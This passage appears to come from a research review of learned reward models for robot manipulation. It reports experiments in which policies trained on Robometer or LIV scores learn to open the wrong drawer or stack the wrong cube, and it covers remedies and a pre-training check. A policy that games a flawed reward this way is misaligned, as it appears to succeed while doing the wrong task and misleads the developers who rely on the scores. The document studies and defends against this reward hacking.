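| Supervised | Robometer | 5 | +10.2 ± 3.4 | +10.9 ± 3.6 |
| Supervised | Robometer, running score | 3 | +5.7 ± 3.2 | +11.1 ± 3.4 |
| Supervised | RoboReward-8B | 3 | +5.9 ± 4.7 | +11.6 ± 3.8 |
| Supervised | True completion | 5 | +13.9 ± 4.4 | +1.6 ± 3.6 |
| Pretrained | Robometer | 5 | +8.4 ± 3.6 | +3.8 ± 3.0 |
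| Pretrained | True completion | 3 | +13.3 ± 3.7 | −1.6 ± 2.9 |

After training on Robometer's scores, the supervised policy opened the right drawer in about 27% of attempts and failed by opening the wrong one in 25%. The control succeeded slightly more often, with little or no increase in wrong-object failures. The researchers later extended the comparison to eight runs with each reward, and the runs trained on Robometer's scores ended with 8.3 ± 3.3 percentage points more wrong-object failures than the control runs. This is strong evidence that the reward caused the increase.

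The running-score row uses the training recipe that Robometer's developers published. Each step's reward is the progress score minus 1, and the attempt ends once the success probability passes 0.6. Wrong-object failures rose about as much as they did with the final score alone. But Luo and colleagues calculated the total from eight frames after the attempt ended and gave it as a single reward, so the test doesn't show what happens when a policy receives a running score step by step.

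In the earlier bowl-moving experiment, Liang and colleagues counted 18 correct acceptances and no false ones from Robometer, compared with 6 correct and 45 false from RoboReward. Evidently, a reward model that makes no false acceptances in one scene can still make them in another.

Luo and colleagues also ran the policies on a real Franka arm without further training, in a set-up that closely matched the simulation. Each condition had 120 trials.

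| Policy | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Trained on Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Trained on true completion | 20.0% | 10.0% |

The 14.2-point gap in wrong-object failures has an interval of about 4 to 25 points, so the effect carries over to a real robot, but its size there is uncertain.

Lee and colleagues reported only success rates for the real robot they trained with RoboReward, so their results can't show whether any particular failure also became more common.

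### The result depends on the decoy

On the stacking task, the starting policy tends to choose a cube by its position, and Robometer gives higher scores to cubes stacked from the second position. With a near-red decoy in that position, training on Robometer raised wrong-object stacks from 20% to 69% of attempts (a change of 48.4 ± 9.2 points), while the control eliminated them.

With the cubes swapped, Robometer's scoring bias favoured the correct cube, and wrong-object stacks fell by 18.0 ± 6.3 percentage points, to zero. They also fell from 18% to zero when the decoy was returned to the second position and training included both near-red and blue decoys. Success reached 88% and 84% in these two experiments. Either experiment alone would have led a developer to conclude that Robometer was safe for stacking.

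Smaller experiments covered more combinations. The policy's weights stayed fixed, and training changed only how often the policy started from each of 24 noise sequences. These experiments also tested LIV, an older model that scores how well the last frame matches the instruction. The table shows the range of changes across runs, in percentage points. The 95% intervals extend 3 to 19 points either side, depending on the run.

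| Task and decoy | Reward model | Change in success | Change in wrong-object failures | Runs with a clear rise in wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer | Robometer | −28 to −3 | +47 to +75 | 5 of 5 |
| Drawer | LIV | −11 to +5 | −17 to +3 | 0 of 6 |
| Stacking, near-red | Robometer | +9 to +30 | +3 to +20 | 2 of 5 |
| Stacking, blue | Robometer | +48 to +64 | −30 to −6 | 0 of 5 |
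| Stacking, near-red | LIV | −8 to +8 | −8 to +2 | 0 of 4 |
| Stacking, blue | LIV | −33 to −20 | +33 to +55 | 4 of 4 |

Robometer had trouble with the near-red decoy and LIV with the blue one, so the decoy that looks most confusing to a person isn't necessarily the one a policy will learn to exploit. With Robometer on the drawer task, success fell in every run, though not always by a clear margin. The policy could concentrate on the few highest-scoring noise sequences, which mostly led to the wrong drawer.

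These experiments show that the problem can occur, but not how often it does. The researchers did all the training in simulation, on two tasks they designed around one tempting mistake. The real-robot trials cover only the drawer task.

### Why good accuracy gave no warning

On the supervised policy's attempts, Robometer scored a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure 85.0% of the time. This measure, the AUROC, is 50% for guessing. But 352 of the 424 failures were attempts that achieved little, and Robometer ranked successes above those 91.4% of the time. Against the 72 wrong-object failures, the figure was only 53.9%. The overall figure is the weighted average:

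(352/424) × 91.4% + (72/424) × 53.9% = 85.0%

Most failures were easy to recognise, so the average masked the ones that mattered. Robometer apparently detects that a drawer has opened, but not whether it is the drawer named in the instruction. When the researchers changed the instruction to specify the top drawer, Robometer still gave higher scores to attempts that had opened the middle one.

To explain which outcomes grow, Luo and colleagues use a simplified model of training. The policy maximises its average reward minus β times a measure of its distance from the starting policy. The best policy under this objective is

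new probability of an attempt ∝ old probability × exp(r/β)

where r is the attempt's score. A smaller β allows a larger change. As in the invented example, an outcome becomes more common at first if its average score is above the average for all attempts.

On the drawer task, Robometer's average score was 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-object failures and 0.32 overall, which implies about 0.18 for the other failures. If every attempt scored the average for its outcome and 1/β were 2, success would rise from 17% to 30% and wrong-object failures from 14% to 23%, fairly close to the measured 27% and 25%. Wrong-object failures can therefore become more common even if the reward model doesn't score them above successes.

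### A check before training

This explanation leads to a test that a developer can run before training:

1. Run the starting policy on a set of test scenes.
2. Label each attempt as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure.
3. Score the attempts with the reward model.
4. Compare the average score of wrong-object failures with that of the attempts they could replace.

If wrong-object failures score higher, training will probably make them more common. The test needs 120 to 512 labelled attempts, compared with 5,040 attempts in one training run. It predicted the outcome correctly in all nine main studies, and the researchers made seven of those predictions before training. The studies are not very independent, though, because they cover only two tasks and share a few starting policies.

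The last step also takes some judgement, because the right comparison depends on which attempts the failure replaces. On the drawer task, a wrong-object failure can replace any other attempt, so the comparison is with the overall average. On the stacking task, it mostly replaces a correct stack, so the comparison is with successes. After the researchers swapped the cubes, wrong-object stacks scored about 0.52 and the average attempt 0.34. A developer using the overall average would have predicted more wrong-object stacks, but they disappeared. Developers therefore have to know something about how the policy chooses between objects before relying on the test.

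### What the researchers tried as a remedy

Training more gently only delayed the problem, because wrong-object failures kept rising as the policy moved away from its starting point. Another fix subtracted the score that an attempt would get if the instruction named the upper drawer, but this made the ranking worse. A third set the reward to zero whenever an unnamed object moved more than 1 mm. Nearly all successful attempts nudge another drawer that far, and under this rule successes fell from 88 to 25 in 512 attempts.

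A separate success classifier worked better. The researchers trained it on 384 attempts labelled from simulator data, many of them made by policies that had already trained against a reward model. Training the pretrained policy with the classifier as its only reward raised success by 15.8 ± 3.6 points and changed wrong-object failures by −1.2 ± 2.6 points. Multiplying the classifier's output by Robometer's score gave almost the same result, so adding Robometer had no measurable benefit.

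The other successful remedy changes the images that Robometer receives. After each attempt, the simulator renders the frames again with every object that the instruction doesn't name in its starting position. If the robot opened the upper drawer by mistake, the new video shows that drawer never moving. On the drawer task, success rose by 14.1 ± 4.1 points and wrong-object failures changed by 1.9 ± 3.7. On the stacking placement that had gone wrong, success rose from 19% to 82% and wrong-object stacks disappeared. On the real robot, the drawer policies trained this way had wrong-object failures in 10.8% of trials.

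Rendering the frames again without moving the objects back didn't help, so the benefit comes from the reset. The method needs no outcome labels, but it needs a simulator that can restore each object. In such a simulator, a developer can often calculate task completion directly, as the control does. Resetting objects is therefore most useful for tasks where success is hard to program but the objects are easy to move back.

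### Choosing actions without training

A reward model can also do damage while the policy's weights stay fixed. *RoboMonkey* (Kwok, Agia and colleagues, 2025) uses one to choose a robot's next action. It samples several actions from the policy and takes a majority vote among them on whether the gripper should open or close. It then fits a normal distribution to the proposed movements, draws new candidates from it, and executes the one the reward model scores highest. The robot repeats this as it moves.

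The reward model learned from 20 million pairs of actions proposed by a reference policy, with the preferred action in each pair being the one closer to a human demonstrator's. With OpenVLA, a policy that takes images and an instruction as input, RoboMonkey succeeded in 47.5% of attempts at four simulated tasks, about 9 percentage points more than OpenVLA alone.

In *Scaling Verification Can Be More Effective than Scaling Policy Learning*, Kwok, Zhang and colleagues (2026) then paired RoboMonkey with a different policy, π0, and tested the pair on instructions that another method had worded to make robots fail. They also tested their own reward model, CoVer, for comparison.

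| Policy | Four familiar tasks | Three tasks with new objects and clutter |
|---|---|---|
| π0 alone | 41.5% | 29.7% |
| π0 with RoboMonkey | 7.5% | 24.7% |
| π0 with CoVer | 57.0% | 61.0% |

On the familiar tasks, RoboMonkey cut the success rate to less than a fifth of what π0 achieved alone on the same instructions. The loss was much smaller on the other tasks, so unfamiliar scenes can't explain the drop. Average success over all seven tasks fell from 36% to 15%.

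The researchers suggest two causes. The reward model learned from OpenVLA's actions, which are quite different from π0's. Also, π0 plans several actions at once, and choosing each action separately breaks up the plan. Only the first cause is distribution shift in the reward model. Choosing randomly among RoboMonkey's candidates would help separate the two causes, because it would break up the plan without using the reward model. CoVer avoids the second cause by scoring whole sequences of actions.

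Training against a reward model can push a policy further than using the model to select among the policy's proposals. Suppose 5% of the proposals are bad and the reward model always scores those highest. The highest-scoring of five proposals will be bad 23% of the time, and the highest-scoring of 40 will be bad 87% of the time. With N proposals, the rate can never exceed N times the original 5%, and it returns to 5% when the developer turns selection off. Training has no such limit, because each update builds on the previous one and the changes remain in the policy's weights.

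Liang and colleagues take the view in their survey that selection requires less of a reward model, which seems right for a single choice among finished attempts. But a robot that selects an action at every step can accumulate errors. If each choice has a 1% chance of ruining the task, 100 choices will ruin it 63% of the time.

### Updating the reward model during training

The reward models in CriticHack all stayed fixed, so its results don't show whether updating them would have stopped the rise in wrong-object failures. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, recommends updating the reward model and policy together because, as the policy changes, its new attempts show where the reward model is wrong. The survey also warns that the two may settle into a form of reward hacking that is harder to notice.

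The most direct evidence comes from *Demonstration-Free Success-Probability Reward Learning for Generalist Robot Policies* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026). Its reward model estimates the probability that an attempt will eventually succeed. The model learns from the policy's own attempts, each with a single label for success or failure. The target for the last frame is the true outcome, 1 or 0. For each earlier frame, the target is the estimate that a slowly updated copy of the model gives for the next frame. If the copy gives 0.7 for the first frame after the robot grasps a cup, the target for the frame before it is 0.7. The final label gradually influences the estimates for earlier frames, back to the start of the attempt.

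The researchers continue training the reward model on the policy's new attempts as the policy improves. On real robots, success rose by 20 to 26 points over the starting policies. In unfamiliar conditions it rose by 35 to 36 points, which was 15 to 20 points more than with the same reward model kept fixed. This is good evidence that updating the reward model can help under distribution shift. Part of the benefit may come from the additional labelled attempts, and testing a fixed model trained on the same number of labels would show how much. Success rates alone can't rule out the kind of hidden damage that CriticHack found.

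The method needs the true outcome of every new attempt it learns from, and people use learned reward models largely to avoid collecting those outcomes. Labels that take less work to collect may not be enough. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) points out that a reward model that keeps learning from a flawed reward will learn the flaw. If Robometer were retrained on its own outputs, for example, it would not learn that the upper drawer is the wrong one.

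A compromise is to collect human judgements once, on the starting policy's attempts. In *CLIFT* (2026), which fine-tunes policies for humanoid robots, people compare 100 pairs of attempts drawn from human-controlled demonstrations and the starting policy. Their preferences determine which of a VLM's scores become training data for a reward model. *CLIFT* then uses this reward model in every later round of fine-tuning. The reward model can learn from the starting policy's mistakes but not from mistakes that appear only later.

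*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) tested whether rewards corrected with human feedback still worked for newly trained policies. They mostly did, but in a simulation of glucose monitoring, performance deteriorated when the new policy trained for much longer than the one used to correct the reward. The paper recommends training a new policy for about as many steps as the correction process used.
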